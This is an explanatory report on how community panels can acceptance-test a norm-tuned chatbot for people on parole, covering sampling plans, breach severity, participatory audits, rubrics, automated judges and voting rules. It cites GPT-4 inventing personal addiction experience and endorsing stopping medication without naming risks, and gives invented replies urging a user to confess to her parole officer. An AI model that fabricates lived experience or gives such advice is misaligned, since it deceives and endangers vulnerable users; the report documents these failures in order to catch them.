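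According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, an industrial sampling plan normally rejects 5% of lots with an acceptable defect rate and accepts 10% of lots with a defect rate the customer wants to keep out. If those rates are 1% and 5%, the panel could meet both limits by judging 132 outputs and allowing three breaches. This convention protects the producer better than the customer, and a community has no obvious reason to adopt it. If the panel judges 150 outputs and still allows three breaches, the two risks are almost equal, at 6.5% for rejecting an acceptable model and 5.5% for accepting an unacceptable one.

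A clean result is also weaker evidence than people tend to think. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives an approximate upper bound of 3/n on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, after n trials without a failure. If the panel finds no breaches in 150 outputs, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 2%.

When the panel finds breaches, it can use the exact method in *Available Guardrails* (2026) to find the highest breach rate consistent with the count at 95% confidence. For three breaches in 150, that rate is 5.1%, so the panel can't quite rule out a 5% rate for a model that only just passes. Allowing only two breaches would rule out a 5% rate, but would also reject about 19% of models whose true rate is 1%.

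### What this means for the panel's time

Huang and colleagues trained their model on 75 principles. A panel that judged four outputs per principle would judge 300 in all. If it found no breach of a principle, the model could still be breaching that principle 53% of the time, because a model with that breach rate has a 5% chance of producing four outputs in a row without a breach (0.47⁴). The 3/n approximation is inaccurate for so few outputs and would give 75%.

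To bring the limit down to 5%, the panel would need 59 clean outputs for each norm, or 4,425 altogether. If each output takes two minutes to judge and three members judge it, that is about 440 hours of work, or 18 hours for each member of a panel of 24. The sample of 150 would take each of them less than 40 minutes. (Two minutes is a guess, and a long conversation would take far longer.)

The panel would do better to choose which outputs it reads. With the same total of 300, it could read 60 for each of five norms, and if all 60 for a norm were clean, the upper limit on that norm's breach rate would be just under 5%. But the panel can't require all 300 to be clean, because a model with a breach rate of only 1% would fail that test 95% of the time. It has to allow a few breaches of ordinary norms, and then either accept a weaker guarantee or read more outputs.

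Some norms, such as truthfulness, need no prompts of their own. Nearly every answer can be truthful or untruthful, so members can test that norm on the whole sample if they check every answer for it. The four-output problem is worst for narrow norms, which apply to few questions. The community could choose the narrow norms that would be most harmful to break, sample those properly, and look for breaches of the others in the search. Its verdict should then list the norms it did not test separately.

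The panel can also save time by judging the outputs in two batches, as the Code of Federal Regulations allows inspectors to do with food containers. A panel might judge 75 outputs, accept the model if it finds no breaches, and reject it if it finds four or more. If it finds one to three, it judges another 75 and accepts the model if the two batches contain no more than three breaches in total. This plan passes 94% of models with a 1% breach rate and 7% of those with a 5% rate, almost the same as before, but the panel reads an average of 110 to 115 outputs.

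Having fewer members read each output would also save time, but it is riskier. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how to divide a budget between items and raters when testing for differences that other raters would also find. When the calculation accounted for raters' behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item in a toxicity data set rose from 9 to 20. A community panel would rarely have 20 people for each output, but if only one member reads each output, that member's strictness can be mistaken for a fault in the model.

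### Severe and minor breaches

A reply that tells someone to confess to her parole officer should count as a worse failure than one that is slightly curt. The Code of Federal Regulations divides container defects into critical, major and minor, according to how much they affect the container's use or appearance. For inspections before shipping, the acceptable levels per hundred containers are 0.25 critical defects, 1.5 major defects and 6.5 defects of all kinds. The whole shipment fails if the sample exceeds the limit for critical defects, major defects or total defects, so having few cosmetic defects can't make up for too many leaks.

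When several defects share a cause, inspectors also count only the most serious one. If a leak has rusted the outside of a can, they record only the leak. Similarly, if an answer sends a user to her parole officer and therefore never mentions the public defender, the panel could record one severe breach.

For the parole chatbot, a severe breach might be advice that could lead to someone losing their liberty, and a minor one might be a patronising tone. Members should agree on the classes before they see any outputs, or they may call a breach minor because the model commits it often.

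No panel can read enough outputs to show that severe breaches are very rare. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.25%, it would need to read about 1,200 outputs without finding one. Inspectors don't prove this about cans either, since their limit is a defect rate at which about 95% of shipments pass. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure. A community can still refuse to tolerate any severe breach in the sample, but to protect itself against them it has to rely mostly on people who know where to look.

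### Searching for the worst failures

A participatory audit organises that search. Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits* describes four stages, in which members identify a system that worries them, study how it works and whom it affects, gather evidence, and use the findings to press for change. In an acceptance test the system is already known, so gathering evidence matters most. The foundation's methods include collecting people's experiences of a system and designing experiments with those people. Members of the Second Life Project might do both by describing advice that once got them into trouble, then asking the chatbot the questions that led to that advice.

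*Queering the Audits* describes an attempt at the Queer in AI workshop during the EurIPS 2025 conference. Sixteen queer people who worked in AI formed four groups, and each group examined one kind of system:

- a mental health chatbot for queer youth;
- a free chatbot that shows adverts based on what users disclose;
- software that removes sexually explicit images;
- the labelling work that trains such software.

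The groups had 30 minutes to fill in worksheets. They sorted possible harms into four types: what a system produces, what behaviour it enables, whom it connects or separates, and the terms on which people use it. The researchers borrowed this scheme from work on the risks children face online. After ten minutes of preparation, the groups presented their main findings and discussed them together.

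The group with the mental health chatbot worried that transcripts from past therapy could teach it to treat queer identities as an illness, and that a chatbot built to please would not challenge harmful thoughts as a therapist might. But they recognised that it could still be worth having for someone with no safe way to see a therapist. A community could turn each of these points into prompts.

The workshop participants, however, worked from written scenarios. They tested no prompts and saw no outputs from the systems, so they identified plausible harms without finding out whether any product causes them. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no comparison audit and can't show that the participants noticed anything a technical audit would have missed. All four groups traced harms back to how developers define a problem and collect data, but the worksheet they all used asked about those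 stages.

The workshop discussions also covered harms that wouldn't show up in any sample of outputs, such as a privacy policy that users can't understand. For people on parole, a similar concern is who can read the chat logs. A search should allow for such questions, even though the panel can't answer them by reading the chatbot's replies.

Real outputs produced more specific findings in Hawai'i. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* describes four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers from two public elementary schools on O'ahu. The researchers showed the teachers material that ChatGPT and Gemini had produced in March 2025, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples and a conversation in which Captain Cook presented his time in Hawai'i as a feat of navigation. Most of the teachers found the puzzle offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the islands' colonisation.

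Some teachers in one workshop saw no bias in an image generator's picture of an 'ohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp. The generator had drawn the stamp wrongly, but participants in that workshop had never heard of it. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop saw at once that the picture was no good. A search team made up of the first group could have reported that the picture had no problems. One teacher had also caught ChatGPT mixing up two traditional stories about Maui, because her class had been reading them, and researchers would have had trouble thinking of that test.

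The teachers then sketched tools for checking outputs. They wanted to trace a source to its author and the author's own teachers, see whose perspective an answer reflected, and flag problems. The researchers used these ideas to design a shared database in which a less experienced teacher can flag an answer for review by someone with more cultural knowledge. A community could copy this arrangement for its search.

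But the workshops were for designing audit tools, and nobody has yet used those tools for an audit. The researchers chose most of the examples, partly for the problems they showed, so we can't tell from the teachers' reactions how often the models fail. The teachers had also volunteered to stay after school, so they may have been more comfortable with AI than other teachers.

Neither project joins a search to a sample. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, come nearer to this with a minimum protocol for auditing software that turns speech into text. It has five steps:

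1. Define the setting, the language varieties, the expected users and the level of risk before choosing test material.
2. Build a test set that includes ordinary requests, specialist vocabulary, idioms, switches between languages, and cases the system should refuse.
3. Appoint fluent members of the community as evaluators, with a technical evaluator and, where the stakes are high, a local expert in the subject.
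4. Label different failures separately, so that a wrong word, a changed meaning and a loss of respect don't merge into one error score.
5. Let community evaluators settle disagreements, record their reasons, and define what needs repair.

In Yoruba, for example, a change of tone can turn one word into another. Word error rate may hide this, so evaluators would mark whether each tone error changed the meaning. The protocol also requires auditors to report how many speakers and recordings they used and under what conditions. A small community may start with a modest test set, but Cunningham and colleagues want larger samples and confidence intervals before anyone makes claims about deployment. If a community can't supply a large panel, they want researchers to say so and narrow the claim.

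This protocol transfers well to a norm-tuned model, particularly its second step, which would put everyday questions about parole in the same test set as the awkward ones. But it gives no sample size or pass mark, and Cunningham and colleagues present it as a proposal that still needs testing with real communities.

None of these projects specifies how to tell a thorough search from a half-hearted one. Members should at least log every prompt they try and the hours they spend, because "no failures found" means little after five people have searched for 20 minutes. They could also form two teams that work separately. If one team finds 12 kinds of failure, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, a rough estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about 4 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious failures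 first.

The organisers must keep the findings out of the random sample's count, and the rule for acting on them must exist before the search begins. A community might decide that a single severe breach stops the release if it recurs in at least two of 20 runs and a real user could plausibly type the prompt. This rule would exclude an answer that took an hour of trickery to extract, but it would cover a reply that tells a frightened user to ring her parole officer and explain everything.

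## How should the panel judge an output, and can an automated judge help?

The panel should decide separately whether each output follows the norm as written and whether it is acceptable to the people it is for. With a single verdict, the developer wouldn't know what to repair.

### Two questions about each output

The two answers can combine in four ways. The examples below are invented answers from the parole chatbot.

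| Follows the norm? | Acceptable? | Example | What it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A user got home after curfew. The reply suggests calling the public defender before the officer. | Nothing to repair |
| No | No | The reply tells the same user to ring the officer at once and admit everything. | Failed training |
| No | Yes | An officer wants a text back within the hour. The reply drafts a short, neutral answer and adds the public defender's number. | A badly written norm |
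| Yes | No | A user has relapsed. The reply puts the lawyer first, then advises being completely open with the therapist whom the parole department pays. | A missing norm, or a badly written one |

When an answer is both a breach and unacceptable, the developer can run the same prompt on the model as it was before training. If the older model gives the same answer, the training had no effect on this point. If it gives a better one, the training made the answer worse.

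An unacceptable answer that follows the norm is harder to diagnose, because the norm may have caused the harm or only failed to prevent it. To find out which, the panel can ask whether anyone could fix the answer without breaking the norm. An editor could delete the advice about the therapist and still list the lawyer first, so the community needs another norm about who employs the therapist. But if the chatbot tells the user with an hour to reply that she should say nothing until she has found a lawyer, nobody can fix the answer without breaking the norm, so the community has to rewrite the norm.

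Both faults appear in *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (Mittal, Kasson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers listed the norms of five Reddit communities for people recovering from opioid use, drawing on the communities' rules, members' votes and earlier research, and had GPT-4 answer members' posts. They didn't train GPT-4 on the norms or include them in its instructions. One norm is to share lived experience, and GPT-4 made some up: "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself." "Subs" is short for Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction. No language model can follow that norm honestly, so a community would have to rewrite it before giving it to a model. Another norm is to validate people's feelings. GPT-4 told someone who wanted to stop their medication that the wish was "completely valid" and didn't mention the risks. It could have done both, so the list lacked a norm about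 mentioning risks. Three of the researchers, who had clinical expertise, decided which replies were harmful, and members of the communities might have judged them differently.

The panel should count outputs that break the norms separately from outputs that are unacceptable. Suppose that, of 150 outputs, 138 follow the norms and are acceptable, five follow the norms but are unacceptable, four break them but are acceptable, and three break them and are unacceptable. That makes seven breaches and eight unacceptable outputs. A plan that allows three breaches would reject this model. If the developer then trained it to follow the norms more strictly, it might lose the four acceptable outputs that broke the norms and keep the five unacceptable ones that followed them. The decision rule therefore needs a limit for each count.

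Panel members should probably judge acceptability before they see the norm. Someone who has just read a norm saying that a lawyer comes first may treat it as the definition of a good answer.

### Verdicts, ratings, comparisons and rankings

A pass-or-fail verdict is the simplest format and the one an acceptance plan needs, but it makes panel members mark borderline answers as either a pass or a fail.

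Ratings let a panel judge an output by degree. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, used ratings in Samiksha, a procedure for testing health chatbots in India. They interviewed five health organisations about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. They then paid native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write 810 questions and judge three models' answers. The raters marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

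A panel using such a scale has to decide in advance whether "somewhat" is a pass. It should also ask about one thing at a time. Samiksha's completeness question was whether an answer gave enough detail without being too long, so "somewhat" could mean too short or too long, and scores on this question varied the most. An average can also hide a serious failure. If 149 answers score five out of five and one that could send somebody back to prison scores one, the average is still 4.97.

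Samiksha's raters also compared answers in pairs, and found this quicker and easier than rating them one by one. But, as with the Montreal images, the preferred answer may still be a failure. Suppose an old model breaks the parole norm in 60% of its answers and a newly tuned one in 25%. A panel that always prefers the answer without a breach, and otherwise picks either one equally often, will choose the new model 67.5% of the time:

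- in 45% of pairs only the old model's answer is a breach (0.75 × 0.60), and the new model wins;
- in 10% only the new model's answer is a breach (0.25 × 0.40), and it loses;
- in the other 45% both answers are breaches or neither is, and the new model wins half.

A developer could truthfully announce that the community preferred the new model by two to one, even if that model still gives one user in four the advice the norm was meant to prevent. Conversely, if both models break the norm in 1% of answers, the new one wins about half the comparisons. This looks like no progress, even though the community might gladly accept either model.

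Rankings give more comparisons for the same amount of reading, since ordering five answers compares ten pairs, but one answer always comes first, even if all five are bad. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* ranks its models this way, so its results can show that training on a more representative panel moved a model towards the public's principles, but not that any of the models would pass an acceptance test.

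Comparisons are useful for choosing between two versions that have both passed. A panel that wants both verdicts and comparisons can judge each answer separately and then say which it prefers. This adds little work because members have already read the answers.

### Hiding the model and recording the reasons

Panel members shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. In a comparison, the organisers can remove the names and shuffle the order. When there is only one model to judge, they can mix in some answers from its predecessor and some from experienced community members. These extra answers also test the panel. If panel members fail the human answers as often as the model's, their standard may be impossible to meet. If they pass nearly everything from a predecessor that the community had already judged inadequate, they may be tired or too lenient.

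Blinding is never perfect. A tuned model may have a habit, such as ending every reply with the public defender's number, that members recognise by the tenth answer. To check for this, the organisers can ask members at the end to guess which answers came from the new model, and see whether the guesses are better than chance.

Members should give reasons for their judgments, because a developer learns little from "fail" alone. Samiksha's raters recorded a voice note for every rating and every choice, which suits people who don't write easily. Coordinators also played them examples of detailed and vague explanations. Raters became more critical once they understood that they were the evaluators and weren't being evaluated themselves. That reassurance may matter even more to people who have spent years supervised by officials.

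As a lighter method, Wang, Epps and colleagues plan in *AI for Abolition?* to have people highlight the parts of a response that support their rating. If two members fail a response, and one highlights the advice about the therapist while the other highlights the tone, the organisers can quickly see that they failed it for different reasons.

Writing reasons takes time, and experiments on choice blindness showed that people can argue fluently for a judgement they never made. A sensible compromise is to ask for a reason with every failure and with a random tenth of the passes. Reasons for passes may reveal that a member approved an answer only because she misread it.

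### Rubrics made with the community

Some norms are too vague to judge an answer by. Panel members can't say consistently whether an answer is "respectful" until they agree on what respect looks like in a chatbot, and a rubric can record that agreement.

One way to find the criteria is to let people name them. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a four-stage process for doing this. Participants first learn the method through examples from an unrelated subject, so that the examples don't suggest criteria to them. They then talk to the model about whatever they like, label its replies with the values they see in them, and meet to agree on which labels matter. In a pilot, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and professionals from India tried this with an AI history teaching assistant. The MIT group's labels for one short account of Thanksgiving included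 "factual", "dry", "incomplete" and "racially biased".

Both groups also used the label "bias", but the Indian group mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group meant race and cultural framing. Two panelists asked only "Is this answer biased?" could therefore give the same score after noticing different things. Soni and colleagues conclude that each label needs a definition and examples. They also found that the task takes training, since early participants wrote labels like "summary" and "introduction", which describe an answer without judging it. They suggest using the results to guide automated judges and to compare models, but haven't tried either.

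Wang and colleagues interviewed nine people who practise restorative or transformative justice, which seek to repair harm and change its causes instead of punishing people. They derived six principles from the interviews and turned them into 12 questions about a model's output. The principle "Violence creates more violence" became two questions, one of them about whether the output avoids words such as "punishment", "shame" and "should". Anyone can check that in seconds, but an answer could avoid all those words and still pressure someone into apologising. A panel using this rubric would therefore still have to judge whether the answer was acceptable. Wang and colleagues had not yet run their evaluation when they described it.

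*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* goes further by scoring new outputs with its rubrics. The researchers held workshops with 27 people, some of them blind or low-vision people in the UK and the others from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants looked at real and generated images of objects from their culture, such as a guide cane or a Keralan racing boat, and said which could represent the object to the public and why. The researchers turned the answers into five to ten yes-or-no criteria per object, all of which an image must meet to pass. For example, a guide cane must have a tip at the bottom and mustn't look like a wooden walking stick.

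A researcher who applied the rubrics by hand agreed with the majority of participants on more than 80% of the workshop images. This is weaker evidence than agreement on new images would be, since the rubrics came from the discussion of those same images. The researchers also dropped criteria that participants disagreed about, such as whether a cane may have red reflective tape. This made the rubrics easier to apply, but a community that did the same with its norms would hide its disputes from the developer.

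The study gives a good reason not to let a language model write the rubric alone. A braille notetaker is a device for reading and writing by touch, but GPT-4o's rubric for one required a display for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind person. Even an accurate rubric might have missed what participants wanted. Some real notetakers have ordinary keyboards, but the blind participants preferred images with braille keyboards, because these emphasise a culture of touch and support their campaign for accessible technology.

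### How far can an automated judge extend the panel?

Testing 75 norms properly would take a panel about 440 hours. An automated judge, a language model asked whether an output meets a norm, could assess the same outputs overnight, but its verdicts might differ from the panel's.

In Samiksha, the automated judges mostly didn't agree with the human raters. Hamna and colleagues had two models, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, score the same answers as the raters. Both models gave nearly every answer close to top marks, while the human scores were lower and about four times as variable. Across individual answers, each model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with each other, so the models agreed with each other more than with the raters.

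Part of the gap may come from the method, since scores bunched near the top vary too little to correlate strongly with anything, and human raters may also disagree among themselves. Still, a panel couldn't use such a judge to find the bad answers. Hamna and colleagues report that people penalised missing information, subtle factual errors and clumsy language that the automated judges tended to miss. The judges did better at ranking whole models. Their rankings matched people's in placing Llama-3.1 last of the three, though GPT-4o put Sarvam-M first where people preferred Qwen3. Sarvam-M put Qwen3 first, as people did, so it showed no sign of favouring its own answers, which were among those it judged.

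An automated judge can also apply a general standard of quality instead of the community's own. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 75,000 human-written comments from 15 Reddit communities. Half the comments were in the top 5% of their community by votes, and the other half were in the bottom 70%. With plain prompting, language models rejected more than 80% of the comments the communities had valued. GPT-4o, for example, marked down swearing, in-jokes and short answers, and overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

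The 80% figure partly reflects the wording of the prompt, which asked whether a comment was in the top 5%. Half of the test comments were, so a model that took the question literally would have said yes far too rarely. With better prompts, the share of valued comments that the models missed fell by nearly 30 percentage points. Votes are also a rough measure of value, since early comments and popular opinions attract more of them.

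Training helped more than prompting. Goyal and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, the chance that the method scores a random valued comment above a random other comment, so guessing gives 0.5. The best prompted model reached 0.62, while a small classifier trained on each community's own votes averaged 0.74. The prompted models answered only yes or no, which tends to lower AUROC, but small language models that also gave only a label reached 0.70 to 0.71 after training.

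A community could therefore train a judge on its panel's past verdicts, but it would need many of them. The classifiers had up to 4,000 labelled comments per community. A single classifier trained on all 15 communities scored almost as well (0.73), so a small community might be able to use other communities' labels. All these comments date from 2016 and 2017, and the prompted models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini) are well behind those of late 2026, so a panel should test the judge it intends to use instead of relying on these figures.

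### What a validation score can hide

Mittal and colleagues tested their automated judge, a Llama 3 model with a separate prompt for each norm, by comparing its labels with human ones on 50 replies per norm. Precision (the share of the judge's positive labels that were right), recall (the share of actual positives it found) and F1 (which combines the two) all ranged from 0.70 to 0.96.

But a random sample of 50 may contain hardly any breaches. The judge labeled 98.8% of replies as obeying the norm against marketing, so a typical sample of 50 would include at most one breach. If F1 treats obeying the norm as the positive case, as the researchers' discussion of errors does, a judge that approved every reply would score about 0.99 on that norm. A panel needs to know how often the judge catches a breach, and it can measure this only with a sample that contains many breaches.

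The judge wrongly treated a reply that repeated the user's own dose as prescribing one, and it mistook "I completely understand your frustration" for a claim to lived experience. An automated judge for parole advice might similarly flag any reply that mentions the parole officer before the lawyer, even one that says not to call the officer yet.

The images of cultural objects show how much a judge's accuracy can vary between tasks. The researchers applied their rubrics by hand to 50 new images of each object and had GPT-4o do the same.

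| Object | Passed by the researchers | Passed by GPT-4o | Good images GPT-4o passed | Bad images GPT-4o failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 83% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 65% | 83% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 22% | 90% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 76% | 85% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 87% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | no good images | 83% |

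GPT-4o agreed with the researchers on 78% to 88% of images for every object, but it still failed seriously on two of them. None of the racing boats was right, yet it passed 17% of them, and it rejected most of the good board games. Its accuracy also varied by criterion. It was right 98% of the time about whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time about whether the braille was valid. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* notes that participants considered many of the criteria GPT-4o handled badly highly important. A community should therefore test its automated judge on each norm separately and have people judge the norms it handles badly.

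An automated judge still needs this check even if its rankings are consistent. In the sortition experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 public principles, then ranked the models' answers to all 3,000 questions five times, with the order shuffled. The five rankings were similar, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.776, where 1 means the same order every time. The paper reports no comparison with human judgements. A judge could be consistent and still misapply a principle, for example by taking "least scary" to mean refusing every ghost story.

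If a developer used a feedback model to train on the norms, it is also risky to use that model or a closely related one as the judge, because it may approve the same misreadings of the norms that its feedback introduced.

### Correcting the count

If the panel knows how often a judge errs, it can correct the judge's total. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the judge flags 12% of outputs as breaches. On outputs that the panel has already labelled, it catches 80% of the true breaches and clears 95% of the good outputs, so it wrongly flags the other 5%. If the true breach rate is p, the share it flags is

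0.12 = 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p)

which gives p = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. In 1,000 outputs, the judge would flag about 75 of the 93 real breaches and 45 good outputs. More than a third of its flags would be false alarms, and it would miss 18 or 19 breaches.

The correction depends on how accurately the panel has measured the judge's two error rates. Suppose the panel measured them on 50 breaches and 200 good outputs, and the judge then classified 5,000 new ones. The corrected estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points either way, giving a range of 5% to 13%. The panel could have got an equally precise estimate by reading about 195 randomly chosen outputs itself, which is fewer than the 250 it labelled to check the judge.

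The correction is unreliable when the judge is poor. For the board game, GPT-4o failed 90% of the bad images but also 78% of the good ones. The formula divides by the difference between those rates, 0.12, so any error in the share of images the judge flags becomes more than eight times as large. The formula can't be used for the racing boat, because there were no good images to show how often the judge passes them.

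A better plan is for the judge to sort the outputs and the panel to decide which are breaches. The judge sorts all 5,000 into two piles, flagged and cleared. The panel then reads 125 outputs drawn at random from each pile, mixed together so that members can't tell which is which. In this example it would find breaches in about 62% of the flagged outputs and 2.1% of the cleared ones. Weighting by the size of each pile gives 0.12 × 62% + 0.88 × 2.1%, which is again about 9.3%. But the margin is now about 2.5 points, as good as if the panel had read about 520 outputs at random instead of 250. Because the panel checks both piles afresh for each model, the estimate doesn't depend on the judge making the same errors on a new version as on the last one.

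This resembles the hybrid that Hamna and colleagues recommend, in which automated judges do the bulk sorting and people check the most important or risky decisions. Organisers will be tempted to skip the outputs that the automated judge clears, but the problems an outsider fails to notice will be among them.

### Why the reference labels must come from the panel

Every figure in the correction depends on who decides what counts as a breach. Suppose the panel would find breaches in 10% of outputs, but the researchers who label the reference set find them in only 6%, because they see nothing wrong with confiding in the department's therapist. A judge that agreed perfectly with the researchers would score 100% in validation, and the corrected breach rate would be 6%. More data would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to the panel's 10%.

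Most of the existing checks have this weakness to some degree. Mittal and colleagues compared their judge with labels from two graduate students and an expert reviewer, all of whom were co-authors. For the cultural objects, the researchers who had led the workshops supplied the reference labels. Some of them belonged to the communities concerned, but the workshop participants labelled none of the 300 new images. Samiksha's raters came closest to a panel. They were native speakers who used chatbots regularly, and about half had also written questions for the test. Even they found accuracy hard to judge, and Hamna and colleagues want experts to assess it with a separate rubric. A parole panel might ask a defence lawyer whether an answer is legally correct and still decide for itself whether the answer is acceptable.

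If a panel rewrites a norm after seeing what the model does, it also has to label outputs again. Neither the panel nor the judge can reuse the verdicts the panel gave under the old wording.

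## What if members of the community disagree about the model?

Panel members may disagree about an answer because one of them made a mistake, because the norm is unclear, or because they want different things from the model. Suppose the parole chatbot tells a user not to ring her officer yet, and a tired member misses the word "not" and records a breach. He would change his verdict if he read the reply again. The panel may also split over the late-night text because the norm doesn't mention deadlines, and a clearer norm would probably settle that disagreement.

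Now suppose the chatbot encourages a user who has relapsed to tell the people he lives with, and that the partners on the panel approve while the members on parole think the decision is his. More careful reading or better wording won't settle this disagreement. A tally of 14 to 10 looks the same in all these cases, so the panel has to find out why it is split before it counts votes.

### Finding the cause of a split

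To measure slips, organisers can ask members to judge some outputs again a day later. A member who slips on 5% of outputs will contradict their first verdict on about 9.5% of the repeats (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Two such members who understand the norm in the same way will also disagree on about 9.5% of outputs. If pairs of members disagree on 25%, slips explain less than half of the disagreement. Some people will remember their first verdict, which makes them look more consistent than they are. If several members change their minds about the same output, the norm is probably the cause.

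The share of outputs on which two members agree can be misleading when breaches are rare. Suppose two members each judge the same 100 outputs:

| | Member B: breach | Member B: no breach |
|---|---|---|
| Member A: breach | 4 | 6 |
| Member A: no breach | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 outputs, which sounds good. But each of them marks 10% as breaches, so if they had done so at random they would still have agreed on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

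κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

If each member had marked half the outputs as breaches and they had still agreed on 88%, kappa would have been 0.76. A low kappa may therefore partly reflect how rare breaches are, so the panel should also publish the table, which shows that both members flagged four of the 16 outputs that either flagged.

Fleiss' kappa measures the same thing for larger panels, but no kappa can show why people disagree. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), six raters agreed about equally on whether an item involved actionable steps (kappa 0.45) and whether it involved a specific method (0.46). Yet a language model's labels matched the human reference much more closely for specific methods.

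Written reasons are more informative. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), paid workers discussed texts they had classified differently, such as product reviews that might be sarcastic. Groups were less likely to reach agreement when more of their members attributed their disagreement to personal taste, an unclear definition or contradictory evidence in the text. But the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have been explaining why they had already failed to agree.

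Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, separate indecision from conflict with two questions about each case: does the rule permit this, and does the rule prohibit it? A person who answers "yes" and then "no" scores 1, and a person who answers "no" and then "yes" scores 0. Anyone who gives the same answer to both scores 0.5, because they can't say what the rule implies. If x is a person's score and x̄ the group's average, disagreement about the case is 4x̄(1 − x̄), which runs from 0 to 1. It divides exactly into two parts:

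4x̄(1 − x̄) = 4 × average of x(1 − x) + 4 × variance of x

The first part measures indecision within individuals and the second measures conflict between them. Suppose ten members consider whether the parole norm permits the chatbot's draft reply to the late-night text. Four say it does, two say the norm prohibits it, and four can't tell. The average is 0.6 and the disagreement is 0.96, made up of 0.40 for indecision and 0.56 for conflict. If none of the ten could tell, the total would be 1, all of it indecision. It would also be 1 if they split five to five, but then all of it would be conflict.

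The conflict part still mixes people who want different things with people who confidently read the same words differently. The panel can separate them by asking each member to write down what the norm requires. Confident but different readings may be common, since Dong and colleagues cite a finding that different interpreters of the same AI constitution agreed only 73% of the time.

The best way to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured individual uncertainty and group disagreement separately when people rated online comments for toxicity. For the most ambiguous tenth of comments, adding context reduced uncertainty by 25.7%. For the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines written after a discussion reduced disagreement by 11.2%. But adding context to every comment raised disagreement by 3.5% on average, perhaps because people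 who now understood the comment could see what they objected to. A panel should therefore supply missing facts, such as how long the user has to reply, where members are unsure, and save discussion for outputs on which members are confident but disagree.

Current evidence gives a community little reason to settle a dispute by making the norm vaguer, and a panel would find a vague norm harder to test. Dong and colleagues studied statements from four public consultations and found no reliable sign that vaguer statements won broader support. In a separate set of statements, written to find common ground in small British groups, fewer people strongly agreed with the vaguer ones and about as many disagreed. These results are correlational, and the ambiguity scores came from language models playing different people. In the one check against human raters, the models' scores correlated only moderately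 with the human scores (a rank correlation of 0.48).

### Turning verdicts into a decision

The panel needs one rule for deciding whether an output is a breach and another for deciding whether to accept the model.

Majority rule can hide a breach that only some members recognise. Suppose members on parole make up 30% of a large panel, and all of them object to an answer that nobody else minds. If three randomly chosen members read it and the majority decides, the panel will record a breach only 22% of the time. Developers face the same problem when they train models on people's labels. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam et al., 2022) points out that majority voting overrides minority groups' labels. Its software lets a developer choose a jury of simulated raters instead, and 14% of the classifications changed when practitioners composed diverse juries.

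The panel would record a breach 66% of the time if one objection were enough. But if three members each wrongly objected to 5% of good answers, together they would flag 14% of them. A single objection should therefore send the output to more readers and then to discussion.

For the final decision, a simple majority is the easiest rule to explain, but it lets a large group impose a model on a small one. A two-thirds rule protects a minority only if that minority makes up more than a third of the voters. Requiring approval from every group gives a small group the same power as a large one.

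Group-aware consensus, which Huang and colleagues used to choose norms, works differently. Applied to acceptance, it is the product of the groups' acceptance rates:

GAC = P(accept | group 1) × P(accept | group 2) × … × P(accept | group k)

Suppose 90% of a group of 600 people accept the model, and 55% of a group of 400 do. Overall, 540 + 220 = 760 of the 1,000 people accept it, or 76%. Group-aware consensus is 0.90 × 0.55 = 0.495, or about 0.50. This is the chance that two people, one drawn at random from each group, would both accept the model, not the share of the community that accepts it.

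The table applies five rules to this vote and to two others with the same group sizes. The cut-off of 0.44 is the score two groups would get if exactly two-thirds of each accepted.

| Rule | 90% and 55% accept | 90% and 40% accept | 70% and 70% accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority overall | Accept (76%) | Accept (70%) | Accept (70%) |
| Two-thirds overall | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Majority in every group | Accept | Reject | Accept |
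| Two-thirds in every group | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Group-aware consensus of at least 0.44 | Accept (0.495) | Reject (0.36) | Accept (0.49) |

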